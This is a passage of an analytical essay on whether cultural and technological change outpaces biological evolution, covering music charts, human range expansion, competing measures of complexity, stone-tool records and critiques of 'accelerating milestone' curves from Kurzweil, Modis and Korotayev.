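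The charts have nevertheless sped up. In *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, Schneider and Gros (2019) found that the number of albums reaching the top rose over three decades from about a dozen a year to about 40. An album used to take more than a month to climb to number one, but now it starts there or never gets there. This is compatible with Leroi's result, because Schneider and Gros measured how quickly albums replace one another, while Leroi's team measured how much new songs differ from old ones. Similarly, a mayfly population replaces all its adults every year but may look the same for centuries. Counting new releases therefore measures how fast cultural products are replaced, rather than how much they change.

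Perreault objected that moths and snails are the wrong comparison because they have a new generation roughly every year. He told Inside Science that, for human beings, the rate of cultural change should be compared with how fast bodies change in a species that reproduces as slowly as we do. If culture changes as fast as moths evolve, it changes much faster than human bodies.

Leroi accepts that even the slowest cultural objects evolve faster than human biology. But he thinks short-lived animals are a reasonable comparison, because songs have short generations too. If a song's offspring are the later songs it inspired, a generation lasts about a year, the time it takes to write, record and release them.

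Perreault and Leroi are both right because they ask different questions. Perreault asks whether culture lets people adapt faster than their genes would, and for that the human generation is the right standard. Leroi's comparison better shows whether culture changes more *per step* than organisms do. The two answers can differ, as in the earlier example of the toolmakers and the ten birds. The birds' average beak grew from 11 to 11.4 units while the blades grew from 11 to 12.4, so the blades changed more than three times as much per generation. But if the birds breed every year and the toolmakers train apprentices every 20 years, the beaks change at about 36,000 darwins and the blades at only about 6,000.

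If songs and moths both have generations of about a year and change equally fast, then songs change faster than human bodies mainly because their generations are shorter. This is a little surprising, because people also alter songs on purpose, which should add to the effect of selection. But deliberate changes add up only if they go in the same direction. Toolmakers who want a better cutting edge will all lengthen their blades, whereas a songwriter may want to sound different from last year's hits, which were a reaction to something earlier.

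The result might therefore be very different for computers and phones, since engineers have pushed them in the same direction for decades. Lambert and colleagues had no suitable data on them, but Leroi expects them to evolve very fast compared with organisms. A rough calculation supports him. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years for decades, a rate of about 347,000 darwins. Perreault's line for artefacts gives about 2,400 darwins over 40 years, so chips would have changed more than 100 times as fast as a typical artefact. This compares a count of parts with lengths and widths, but no reasonable correction would remove so large a difference. Lambert and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about songs, novels, medical topics and cars, but poor evidence about technology as a whole.

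### How long would another mammal have taken?

If culture lets humans adapt faster than their genes would, humans should also have spread into new environments faster than other animals. Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, tried to estimate how much faster. According to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet*, he compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 land mammal species and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the size of a group's range relates to three rough indicators of how much the group has evolved: its age, its number of species and how much those species differ in body mass.

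People live on about 51 million square miles of land. From the relationships he found, Perreault estimated that a typical group of mammals would need about 88 million years to spread that far and would split into some 2,200 species in the process. Human beings did so in about 300,000 years, nearly 300 times faster, and remained a single species. The grey wolf, the wild mammal with the largest range, covers half as much land as people do.

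He also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human cultural groups. He found that humans are generalists as a species, but that local groups are specialists. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* gives the example of Kalahari hunter-gatherers, who might not survive long in Greenland, and the Inuit, who might do as badly in the Kalahari. In other mammals, that degree of local specialisation usually requires separate species.

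The sixfold difference between artefacts and animals is in how much they change over 1,000 years, whereas the factor of 300 is in how long it takes to reach a fixed result. Comparing times favours culture much more, because change in animals accumulates so slowly. On the lines from the 2012 study, a typical artefact changes by 42% in 1,000 years, while a typical animal trait would need over four million years to change by the same percentage.

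The estimate of 88 million years may still be too high. It uses a group's age as the time the group took to spread, but some groups may have reached their present range early and stayed there. It also extrapolates from many groups of mammals to a range that hardly any of them approach. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, people would have spread about 30 times faster than other mammals.

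It is less certain that culture is the whole explanation. Perreault measures how unusual humans are and attributes the difference to culture, but humans are unusual in other ways too. Mesoudi, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that the explanation could instead be social cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination of these. Language and cooperation are hard to separate from culture, since children learn language from other people and Perreault himself counts cooperative norms among the things that culture passes on. Intelligence is a stronger alternative, because a clever enough animal might work out how to survive in the Arctic without being taught. But if intelligence alone were enough, people would not need to learn from the Inuit before living in Greenland.

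However, a species can spread around the world without its tools becoming more complex, if each group swaps one set of skills for another. Perreault's artefact rates do not track complexity either. A pot whose walls double in thickness gets the same rate as one whose walls become half as thick, and neither is necessarily harder to make than before. Similarly, loud guitars can leave the charts and come back without the music becoming more complex.

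## Has culture become more complex than living things?

A mobile phone is more complex than a stone axe. It is much harder to say whether it is more complex than a mouse, because researchers have never agreed on a measure of complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) lists nine definitions of complexity for technology alone, and the same object can score high on one and low on another. For example, an automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one, but the driver has less to do.

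The level of complexity is also separate from its rate of growth. A sapling may grow faster than an old oak and still be much smaller. Machines could likewise be gaining complexity faster than organisms while remaining far simpler, so rapid growth in technology's complexity does not show that it has overtaken that of living things.

### A person and a toaster

A person and a household toaster make a good test of any measure, since nobody doubts which of them is more complex.

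One common measure of complexity is the number of different kinds of parts. The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt used it in the 1970s to compare tools for getting food. A toaster has perhaps a hundred kinds of parts, if we count each distinct screw, spring and wire. The human body has a few hundred kinds of cells by the usual count, but at least 20,000 kinds of proteins, so by this measure it is more complex than a toaster whichever we count. A car, with several thousand kinds of parts, is more complex than the body if we count cells but less complex if we count proteins.

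We could instead count the levels of parts within parts. A toaster has about three: the toaster, its lever mechanism, and the spring inside the mechanism. A person has at least six: the body, organs, tissues, cells, structures inside cells, and proteins. A phone also has about six: the phone, its circuit board, a chip on the board, the chip's processor cores, their logic gates, and the transistors in each gate. By this measure, some artefacts are about as complex as we are, although someone who divided the body or the phone differently would get a different number.

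The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. A row of a million zeros has a very short description, whereas a record of a million coin tosses usually has none much shorter than the record itself. One problem with this measure is that a random string of DNA would score at least as high as a working genome. Another is that nobody can calculate the shortest description of anything large. Compressing a file only gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest description.

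With those reservations, the human genome fits into about 700 megabytes, and the rough estimate of its useful part was 49 megabytes. The source code of Linux, the core of the operating system on most web servers, compresses to about 150 megabytes. Linux therefore falls between the two figures for the genome, while the drawings for a toaster would probably fall well below both. Neither the genome nor the code is a complete description, since the genome needs a living cell to read it and the code needs a computer. The genome also leaves out everything a person has learned.

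The toaster loses on all of these measures, as it should. It wins on the remaining one, the flow of energy per gram.

### Energy per gram

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson rejects counts of parts and measures of information as too hard to define and apply. He proposes energy rate density instead, which is the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second. If $P$ is the power and $m$ the mass, then

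$$\Phi_m = \frac{P}{m}$$

Chaisson measures complexity by the energy flowing through a system per unit of mass, in ergs per second per gram (one watt per kilogram equals 10,000 of these units). He reasons that stars, organisms and cities last only as long as energy flows through them, and that more complex systems need more energy for their size. He divides by mass because otherwise any star would rank as more complex than any flower. The table gives some of his values.

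| System | Energy rate density, in erg per second per gram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 2 |
| Plants, worldwide average | 900 |
| Reptiles | 3,000 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Mammals, average | 40,000 |
| Birds | 90,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Human society, worldwide average | 500,000 |
| Car | 1,000,000 |
| Society in the United States | 2,000,000 |
| Jumbo jet | 27,000,000 |

The order looks sensible at first, with living things scoring higher than stars and brains higher than bodies. Chaisson concludes that societies and their machines are "plausibly the most complex systems known", and that the human body isn't the most complex among animals.

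The figure for the body is easy to check. A person runs on about 130 watts, or $1.3 \times 10^9$ ergs per second. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, this gives

$$\Phi_m = \frac{1.3\times10^{9}}{7\times10^{4}} \approx 19{,}000$$

A toaster that draws 1,000 watts and weighs 1.5 kilograms scores about 6.7 million. That is about 360 times the person's score, 45 times the human brain's and nearly seven times that of Chaisson's car.

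Energy rate density counts wasted energy in full. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) himself lists toasters among the appliances that run far below their possible efficiency, and estimates that society wastes about two thirds of the energy it uses. An old 60-watt light bulb that weighs 30 grams scores 20 million, almost as much as a jumbo jet. The LED bulb that replaced it contains more electronics but scores less than a tenth as much, so this measure ranks it as less complex.

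Chaisson expects outliers, and says that a particular bird or device need not lie exactly on his curve. He claims only that each broad type of system has a typical range of energy rate density, and he finds no strong link between this measure and evolution among individual animal species. He also distinguishes structure from function. A computer that is switched off keeps its structure but has no energy rate density. He thinks that both contribute to a system's score, and that nobody can yet work out how much each contributes.

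These are reasonable qualifications, but the toaster is still off by a factor of hundreds, and kettles, irons and hairdryers would be too, for the same reason. Some of Chaisson's own figures also fit his argument poorly. The heart and the gut score about as high as the brain, and a baby's brain scores several times higher than an adult's because it is growing.

He also warns against comparing an animal at rest with one in motion. By his figures, a fasting adult lying still scores 12,000 and a cyclist 200,000, while an accelerating cheetah reaches about a million, the same as a car. But his own comparison of people with cars makes this mistake, because it sets a person's average over a whole day against a car with its engine running. He assumes the average car burns a million kilocalories of petrol a day, or about 120 litres. At a more realistic five litres a day, his 1.6-tonne car averages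 12,000 over 24 hours, the same as the adult lying still. The jumbo jet would stay ahead, since airliners spend much of the day in the air. If the toaster runs for five minutes a day, its average falls to about 23,000, still slightly more than a person's.

Energy rate density is a useful measure of how intensively a system uses energy, but it isn't a good enough measure of complexity to rank a machine above a person, or a person above a mouse.

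### Counting the people inside

A society contains people, so it has every kind of part that a person has, plus others such as roads and telephones, and at least one more level of nesting. By these measures a society is more complex than a person by definition, just as a rowing boat with its crew aboard is more complex than the crew, so the comparison doesn't show what culture has achieved.

Energy rate density avoids this difficulty because it is an average, so adding people need not raise it. But it has its own counting problem. Chaisson calculates the figure for society by dividing all the energy people use by the mass of the people alone, leaving out the mass of buildings, roads and vehicles. He compares society to an ant colony, which a biologist would weigh without its tunnels.

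The comparison fails because tunnels don't burn fuel, while machines do. Each person in the world accounts for about 2,600 watts on average, of which only 130 flow through the body. The rest flows through engines, furnaces and power stations, so Chaisson counts the machines' energy but not their mass. If we include that mass, society's score falls to that of a single body at about 1,300 kilograms of people and equipment per person. Chaisson's average car alone weighs more than that, and each person's share of the world's buildings and roads must weigh far more.

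We could instead treat each person as a single part and count the kinds of parts by occupation. The American government's list of occupations has 867 entries, while the human body has a few hundred kinds of cells, so by this count a modern economy has slightly more kinds of parts. But the difference means little, because a statistician could split "teacher" into twenty jobs and a biologist could split "neuron" into thousands of types.

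Chaisson's figures are better evidence about growth. By his estimates, plants took 320 million years to raise their energy rate density fourfold, from early conifers to the ancestors of maize and sugar cane. Energy use per person has risen fivefold in the 10,000 years since farming began. Some of that increase is waste, and part of the energy now flows through machines whose mass he ignores, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Societies have increased their energy use much faster than plants did, but this doesn't make them more complex than a plant.

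### Is there a trend in biology?

If life has no tendency to become more complex, a rise in technological complexity would depart from biological evolution rather than continue it.

Genome size shows no such tendency. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the human genome 3.2 billion base pairs, compared with 365 million for a pufferfish and 133 billion for a lungfish. Gene count doesn't show it either, since humans have about 22,300 genes, bananas 37,000 and apples 57,000. Chaisson uses these numbers to argue against measuring complexity by information. They show that genome length is a poor guide to the complexity of the body the genome builds, but they are weaker evidence about the shortest description, because much of a large genome consists of repeated sequences.

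Still, the most complex organisms alive today are surely more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, when all life consisted of single cells. But random wandering away from a minimum, which Szathmáry mentions, could produce this increase without any tendency towards complexity. Suppose 16 lineages start at level 1, the lowest level of complexity at which life is possible. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up by one and the other half move down by one, except that lineages at level 1 stay there instead of moving down. After four steps, six lineages are at level 1, four at level 2, four at level 3, one at level 4 and one at level 5. Level 1 is still the most common, but the average has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum from 1 to 5, even though any lineage above level 1 was as likely to move down as up.

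The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularised this explanation in the 1990s. He stressed that bacteria have always been the most common form of life, as one would expect if lineages merely spread away from a minimum level of complexity. A drive towards complexity should have moved the whole distribution upwards and left few lineages near the minimum.

The two explanations also make different predictions about lineages well above the minimum. If there is a drive, descendants should usually be more complex than their ancestors, and if there is none, they should become simpler about as often as they become more complex. The biologist Daniel McShea tested this with the backbones of several groups of mammals, measuring how much an animal's vertebrae differ from one another. He found about as many decreases as increases. This is good evidence against a strong drive in backbones, but other parts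 of the body might behave differently.

Vaesen and Houkes report that McShea reviewed the wider evidence in 1991 and found too little to decide whether complexity generally increases, partly because biologists had picked examples that suited the claim. He suspected that they were projecting the progress they saw in technology onto evolution. Nobody had properly tested the same claim about technology either.

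### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are the best place to start because they are the only record of technology that covers the whole of human evolution. People also made them in much the same way throughout, by striking flakes off a stone, and for similar purposes such as cutting and scraping. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) compared how complex toolmaking was at different times.

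Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, define 33 distinct manufacturing techniques, such as heating the stone so that it flakes better, striking it with a soft hammer or grinding an edge. They record which ones archaeologists have reported at each of 100 sites. A toolmaker who strikes 50 similar blows uses one technique, so the number of techniques measures the variety of steps, not the amount of work.

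To see what is possible without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault also scored tools made by other primates, by people with no experience of working stone, and by random flaking. These took between one and six steps. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges for the archaeological tools:

| Time before present | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years | 1–6 |
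| 1.8 million to 600,000 years | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years | 5–18 |

Scientific American reports that a flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make 2.6 million years ago, and a blade from Finland took 19 about 10,000 years ago, one more than the maximum in the university's range. Paige and Perreault conclude that people began to accumulate technological knowledge rapidly around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated.

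Some of the rise at the top of the range could come from sampling. Most sites in the dataset date from the last few thousand years, and a larger sample of sites is more likely to include an exceptionally elaborate tool. Rare techniques are also more likely to turn up in large collections, and the dataset doesn't record the size of each collection. But more sampling should also turn up more very simple tools, so it can't explain why the bottom of the range rose from one step to five. Selective reporting might explain that, since archaeologists tend to describe the most distinctive tools from a site and neglect the plain ones. The dataset also has no sites from South America, West Africa, or most of Asia.

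The date of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. An earlier analysis of 1,197 collections, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), found that by about two million years ago people were relying on tools too complex for random flaking to produce. Paige placed the later acceleration somewhere in the last million years, but warned that uncertain site dates and the large share of recent sites could affect the result. The two dates mark different events, since tools could slightly exceed what chance produces long before they began to improve quickly. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* favours a late start for cumulative culture, arguing that the toolmakers of this early period could probably have worked out their methods without copying them.

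Levels of nesting also increased. According to Vaesen and Houkes, removing a flake involved four levels of action within action in the Oldowan, the oldest widespread tradition, and six in the Late Acheulean, which began about half a million years ago. The extra levels come from preparing the edge of the stone before striking it. But *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* described each toolmaking sequence by a set of rules and found that Acheulean sequences had deeper nesting than Oldowan ones but needed fewer rules, so which tradition appears more complex depends on the measure.

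On any of these dates, growth was extremely slow at first. For well over a million years, tools remained simple enough for an untrained beginner to make. That period was probably longer than the surviving tools show, because a statistical model in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Even after growth sped up, the number of steps needed to make the most elaborate tools took 600,000 years to rise from seven to 18. People of that time had as many kinds of cells as we do, so for nearly all of prehistory toolmakers were far more complex than their tools.

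### Does technology in general become more complex?

The most elaborate stone tools are only some of the stone tools people made, and stone tools are only one kind of technology. Vaesen and Houkes point out that people went on making simple flakes long after they had learned to make better tools, in some Mediterranean regions until the 1960s. Some of the stones Neolithic farmers used to grind grain took only one step to produce, finding a suitable stone. A history that goes from the first flake through the handaxe to the computer leaves out these simple tools.

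At one cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, archaeologists counted the blows needed to make 11,667 stone artefacts from layers spanning about 95,000 years, and found that the median number per artefact did not change. This is compatible with Paige and Perreault's result, because the most complex tools in the world can become more complex while the typical tool in one place stays the same. Technology may therefore resemble Gould's picture of life, in which the upper limit of complexity rises while many organisms stay simple.

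For a fair test of whether complexity usually increases, Vaesen and Houkes want a representative sample of human technologies, with known ancestors and descendants and a stated measure. They found no study that met these conditions. The nearest were these:

- European cookery books from the Middle Ages to modern times, in which recipes gained steps and ingredients
- American patents from 1835 to 2005, which came to combine more categories of technology per invention
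- software, which gains lines of code as it ages, although its parts do not become more densely connected relative to the number of possible connections
- early stone tools, for which the evidence was mixed

The software studies even disagree about whether programs acquire more alternative paths from start to finish. Programmers have good reason to prevent this, since complicated programs contain more errors and cost more to maintain. Manufacturers simplify their products too. In 1983 the British company W&T Avery introduced a shop scale, and three years later replaced it with one that did the same job with far fewer parts. Measured by its number of parts, the scale had become simpler, although the company had learned more about making scales.

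Vaesen and Houkes conclude that the evidence is too limited to show whether technology generally becomes more complex. The 2024 study of stone tools, published after they wrote, covers more time and more places than the evidence they had, so the case for increasing complexity is now stronger when measured by the number of manufacturing steps, but hardly stronger by the other measures. The large growth in transistors per chip has increased the number of parts but not the number of kinds of parts, because the transistors are nearly all alike.

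The random-walk model doesn't settle the question. Average complexity rises in the model because complexity has a minimum and steps up and down are equally likely and equally large. Vaesen and Houkes note that none of these conditions need hold for technology. If engineers simplify more often than they elaborate, or in bigger steps, average complexity could stay flat or fall.

The choice of measure also affects what researchers infer about causes. Earlier models had linked complex technology to large populations, but Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the link weakens considerably when complexity is measured by how densely a technology's parts interact. Greater complexity also does not always make a tool better. An Inuit harpoon for hunting seals has a float that makes it harder for the seal to dive, but a second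 float would make the harpoon more complex and harder to aim.

### Termites and spears

Comparing human artefacts with animals' bodies may be unfair to culture, since animals make things too. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich remarked that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of other animals. Some termites build mounds with ventilation shafts, nurseries and chambers where they grow fungus, and weaverbirds tie knots in their nests. Hundreds of thousands of years ago, hunters at Schöningen in Germany used spears made from a single piece of wood, and people in New Guinea and Australia still used such spears in recent times. These termite mounds have far more kinds of parts and levels of nesting than the spears.

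But Vaesen and Houkes also observe that hunting with such a spear takes a great deal of skill and knowledge of the prey and its surroundings. A hunter has to know where the animals drink, how close they will let a person come and which way they will run. None of this is visible in the spear, so counting its parts misses most of what its users had learned from one another. Counting parts would also overstate how much the user of a modern camera has to know, because the camera has thousands of parts but takes almost no skill to use.

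A bicycle has more kinds of parts than any termite mound, so human artefacts had become more complex than those of animals by the nineteenth century at the latest, and probably much earlier. For most of the three million years before that, they were no more complex than animal artefacts. This late, sudden increase looks like acceleration, and the Swedish researcher Börje Ekstig has tried to fit it to the same curve as the evolution of life.

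## Do life and knowledge lie on one accelerating curve?

Ekstig and several other writers think that the milestones of life and culture, from the first cells to the computer, lie on a single curve. In their view, the time between milestones has been shrinking in a regular way for about four billion years. If they are right, knowledge would continue evolution in a strong sense, since the pace of past biological change would roughly predict the pace of invention.

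The best-known version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2001 called it the law of accelerating returns. In his view, each advance supplies the means for making the next, so advances come faster and faster. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred. With both axes going up in powers of ten, the points fell close to a straight line. He expected a "singularity" around 2045, when change would become too fast for unaided people to follow. Much of his data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks change is about to slow down.

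### Turning milestones into numbers

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 13 lists of major events, 302 events in all, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the printing press. He then defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity that milestone $i$ adds is

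$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where $I$ is the shared importance and $\Delta T_i$ the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by another after 100 years therefore adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by another after 1,000.

This is a strange measure of complexity, because the value of each milestone depends entirely on how soon the next one comes. Modis is actually measuring how often milestones occur. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list. In the most recent list, from *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the Internet (1995) and artificial intelligence (2023) are 28 years apart. Adding Facebook in 2004 would cut the gap after the Internet to nine years and triple the complexity that the Internet added in 1995.

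### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Something that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years, however large they get, and never become infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, argues that the milestones follow a hyperbola:

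$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

Here $y$ is the number of milestones per year, $t$ is the date, and $C$ and $t^*$ are constants. For the part of Modis's list that covers life on Earth, Korotayev found that $C$ is 2.054 and $t^*$ is 2029. In the year 1029, with 1,000 years left, the formula gives about one milestone every 500 years. In 1829 it gives about one a century, in 2019 about one every five years, and a day before the end about two a day. Starting from 1029, the rate doubles after 500 years, then after another 250, then after another 125, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 1,000 years. At $t^*$ the denominator is zero and the rate is infinite.

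Modis's own "exponential" forecast has the same property, because he plotted complexity against each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its date. He predicted gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.7 years between the next milestones. These add up to about 25 years, and including further milestones barely changes the total.

Korotayev's formula fits Modis's list extremely well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) of 0.9989. For a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, $R^2$ is 0.9991 and $t^*$ is 2027.

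Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in either year. He compares the milestones with world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that the population had grown hyperbolically. They called their article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", after the date when their formula gave an infinite population. A rounded version of the formula puts the population in millions at $215{,}000/(2027 - t)$, where $t$ is the year. This gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, close to the actual 3.7 billion. But it gives 8 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and 31 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. In November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion.

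Population had left the curve by the early 1970s, about half a century before the date at which the curve became infinite. Korotayev expects the milestones to leave their curve too, and interprets $t^*$ as a sign that growth must stop accelerating and begin to slow at around that time. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. But the studies of technology and economic growth he cites as evidence date from 2020 or earlier, so they don't cover recent progress in AI.

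### Ekstig's growing child

Ekstig started from the development of one person. In his paper in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009), a collection edited by Clément Vidal, he observes that what appeared early in our ancestry also tends to appear early in our lives. The backbone is about 600 million years old and forms about three weeks after conception. Many teenagers learn science that is about 400 years old. On a log-log plot, such traits lie near the line

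$$\ln t_o = 5.12 - 0.39 \ln t_p$$

where $t_p$ is how many years ago a trait first appeared and $t_o$ is the age, in years from conception, at which a person today acquires it. For a skill that is 1,200 years old, this gives an age of about ten.

To estimate complexity from ages, Ekstig assumed that complexity had grown exponentially throughout evolution. He then adjusted the growth rate for different periods until the corresponding curve for a growing child looked realistic, "according to my subjective judgment". He concluded that our lineage had reached about 30% of its present complexity a million years ago, and that culture and science had added most of the other 70%.

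The split depends almost entirely on the growth rates. If the slowest rate Ekstig used had applied throughout, our ancestors would have had 90% of today's complexity a million years ago, whereas with the fastest they would have had practically none. He also assumed acceleration, so the model can't be evidence for it. He leaves out technology, farming and music because children don't pick them up in stages that follow their history, so his curve can't show whether computers continue the trend that began with the first animals.

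### A history without acceleration

The most serious objection to milestone lists is that people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose something equally important has happened every year, so history has never accelerated. A historian listing milestones in 2000 picks one from that year and one from 1975, then leaves gaps that double in length going back, because the distant past seems less eventful.

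| Milestone | Years until the next | Years left until 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 425 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 1225 | 400 | 800 |
| 1625 | 200 | 400 |
| 1825 | 100 | 200 |
| 1925 | 50 | 100 |
| 1975 | 25 | 50 |

The time until the next milestone is always half the time left until 2025, so the rate is

$$y = \frac{2}{2025 - t}$$

This is an exact straight line on a log-log plot, and nearly the same formula that Korotayev fitted to Modis's list. The singularity always falls 25 years after the historian writes, because 25 years is the shortest gap the historian uses. A historian with the same habits in 1600 would have found a singularity in 1625.

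The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility about his own list. *2006* (2007) places the invention of writing 64 lifetimes before a convergence around 2040, and the invention of printing in China 16 lifetimes before it. But he wondered whether memory gives equal space to periods that double in length with each step into the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he suggested that this might be why there have always been prophets who think the end is near. Modis considered the same explanation in 2012 and conceded that fading memory alone would be enough to produce his pattern.

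So a straight line through a list of milestones is poor evidence for or against the idea that history has accelerated. The record of stone tools, however, gives good reason to think that technology has.

### How the lists were made

Modis tried hard to avoid bias. After critics objected to the 20 milestones he had first used, which came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, he looked for independent lists. These included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the Universe into one year, and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. But the biochemist Paul Boyer sent his list without dates, so Modis added them, and another list was Modis's own. He included it partly because almost nobody else had covered the twentieth century. Relying largely on his own list for that period is a considerable weakness, since the latest milestones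 determine whether the curve keeps rising.

The way Modis combined the lists is a bigger problem. He sorted the events into periods whose lengths increased logarithmically going back in time, chose the periods so that each would contain one cluster of events, and made each cluster a canonical milestone. Periods like these tend to produce milestones with ever shorter gaps between them, much as the historian's doubling gaps did. Modis says the clusters were already visible when he plotted the events on ordinary scales, but he still chose the periods to fit them.

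The later version, Modis (2025) in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the domestication of fire and reduces 128 events to 14 milestones. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for help, and added 25 milestones that he got from ChatGPT, then checked and edited. People tend to dwell on recent events, and ChatGPT was trained on what they have written about the past, so its milestones probably overrepresent recent events too.

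The lists also change subject. Modis's earlier list moves from cells to animals with backbones, then to apes, then to people, and by the end mostly to science and industry. It includes the first orangutan but nothing that happened to bacteria in the last billion years. Part of the acceleration comes from looking more closely at ourselves as the list nears the present.

A very high $R^2$ doesn't mean much here either. If each milestone's distance from $t^*$ were a random fraction, between 20% and 80%, of the previous milestone's, a milestone $x$ years before $t^*$ would have a rate between $1.25/x$ and $5/x$. $R^2$ would usually still exceed 0.99, because this fourfold scatter is small compared with the range of $x$, which runs from billions of years down to a few.

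Korotayev acknowledges a related problem with another of his series, which covers the early Universe and has an $R^2$ of 0.999996. Each event came so long after the previous one that the gap between them nearly equals the time from the Big Bang to the later event. Dividing 1 by the gap therefore gives the expected curve almost regardless of the dates. The problem also affects the series for life on Earth, but less, because the gaps there are a smaller share of the time left.

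### Two independent lists

Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other, from different sources, and still produced almost the same curve. He had distrusted both lists until he fitted them himself. He also points out how little they have in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Modis put the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago and Panov put it 650,000 years ago. (Modis has since moved it to 700,000.)

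This seems to me to count against Korotayev, or at least not for him.

The two men agree about the spacing of the turning points but not about which events they were. If they had found real turning points, they should agree about both. One would expect two people who remember the past in the same way to agree only about the spacing.

World population is a better defence because measuring it doesn't require choosing milestones. Early estimates are imprecise, but population grew roughly hyperbolically for centuries, perhaps because more people produce more inventions and inventions let more people live. This supports acceleration in human history, but it is no evidence about the three and a half billion years of life before humans. Korotayev himself attributes the close match between the dates largely to coincidence. Counts of scientific papers would also avoid the choice of milestones, but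 they cover only recent history.

### Waiting for the next milestone

Forecasts are a fairer test than fits to past data, and Modis made two in 2002. His exponential fit put the next milestones in about 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. His other fit, a bell-shaped curve describing the growth rate of something that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, put them in 2033 and 2078. The bell curve fitted the past somewhat better, but as David LePoire notes in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, one could interpret the data either way.

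In his 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, published under the same title, Modis reported that three of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve were due and none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), he reported that all five were overdue and took this as confirmation that change was no longer accelerating.

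But Modis also decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who wanted the exponential forecast to succeed could have chosen the smartphone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. A year after the 2024 paper, Modis added AI to the list and dated it to 2023. That made the gap after the Internet 28 years, which is closer to the bell curve's forecast of 38 than to the exponential's 13.

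Modis now thinks complexity is near its peak and expects the next milestone around 2050. Both estimates depend heavily on the last few gaps between milestones (46, 46 and 28 years in his 2026 table), because milestones before the Renaissance hardly affect where the curve bends. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years and the peak would look further off.

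Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline, which he illustrates with cream stirred into coffee. The pattern is simple at first, becomes complicated as the cream swirls, and is simple again once everything has mixed. This gives little reason to think that society must follow the same path, because the coffee is treated as a closed system, while society keeps taking in energy from sunlight and fuel. Modis recognises that the world is an open system.

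### The same curve from different causes

If better data did put life and knowledge on one hyperbola, it would be a remarkable discovery, because it would mean that acceleration began long before culture and that the pace of change in both had depended in a similar way on what had already accumulated. But it wouldn't show that the same process was responsible throughout, since different processes can produce the same curve. For example, cell division makes bacteria in a fresh dish grow exponentially, and compound interest does the same for money in a savings account.

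Korotayev finds the same type of curve, running in the opposite direction, in the early Universe, where new structures formed less and less often. He attributes that slowdown to the cooling of the Universe, and the acceleration on Earth to feedback, in which a more complex system takes less time to reach its next jump. He says he doesn't know why such different mechanisms produce such similar curves. Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2025), in *Biological and Social Phases of Big History and Universal Evolution*, likewise warn that similarity between biological and social evolution "does not imply commonality".

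Ekstig (2024), in *Selection and Increasing Complexity in Evolution*, argues that selection drives the growth of complexity in both life and culture. He may be right about some of culture, but no curve of milestones could establish that. As with the toolmakers' blades, we can't tell from the total change how much of it selection caused.

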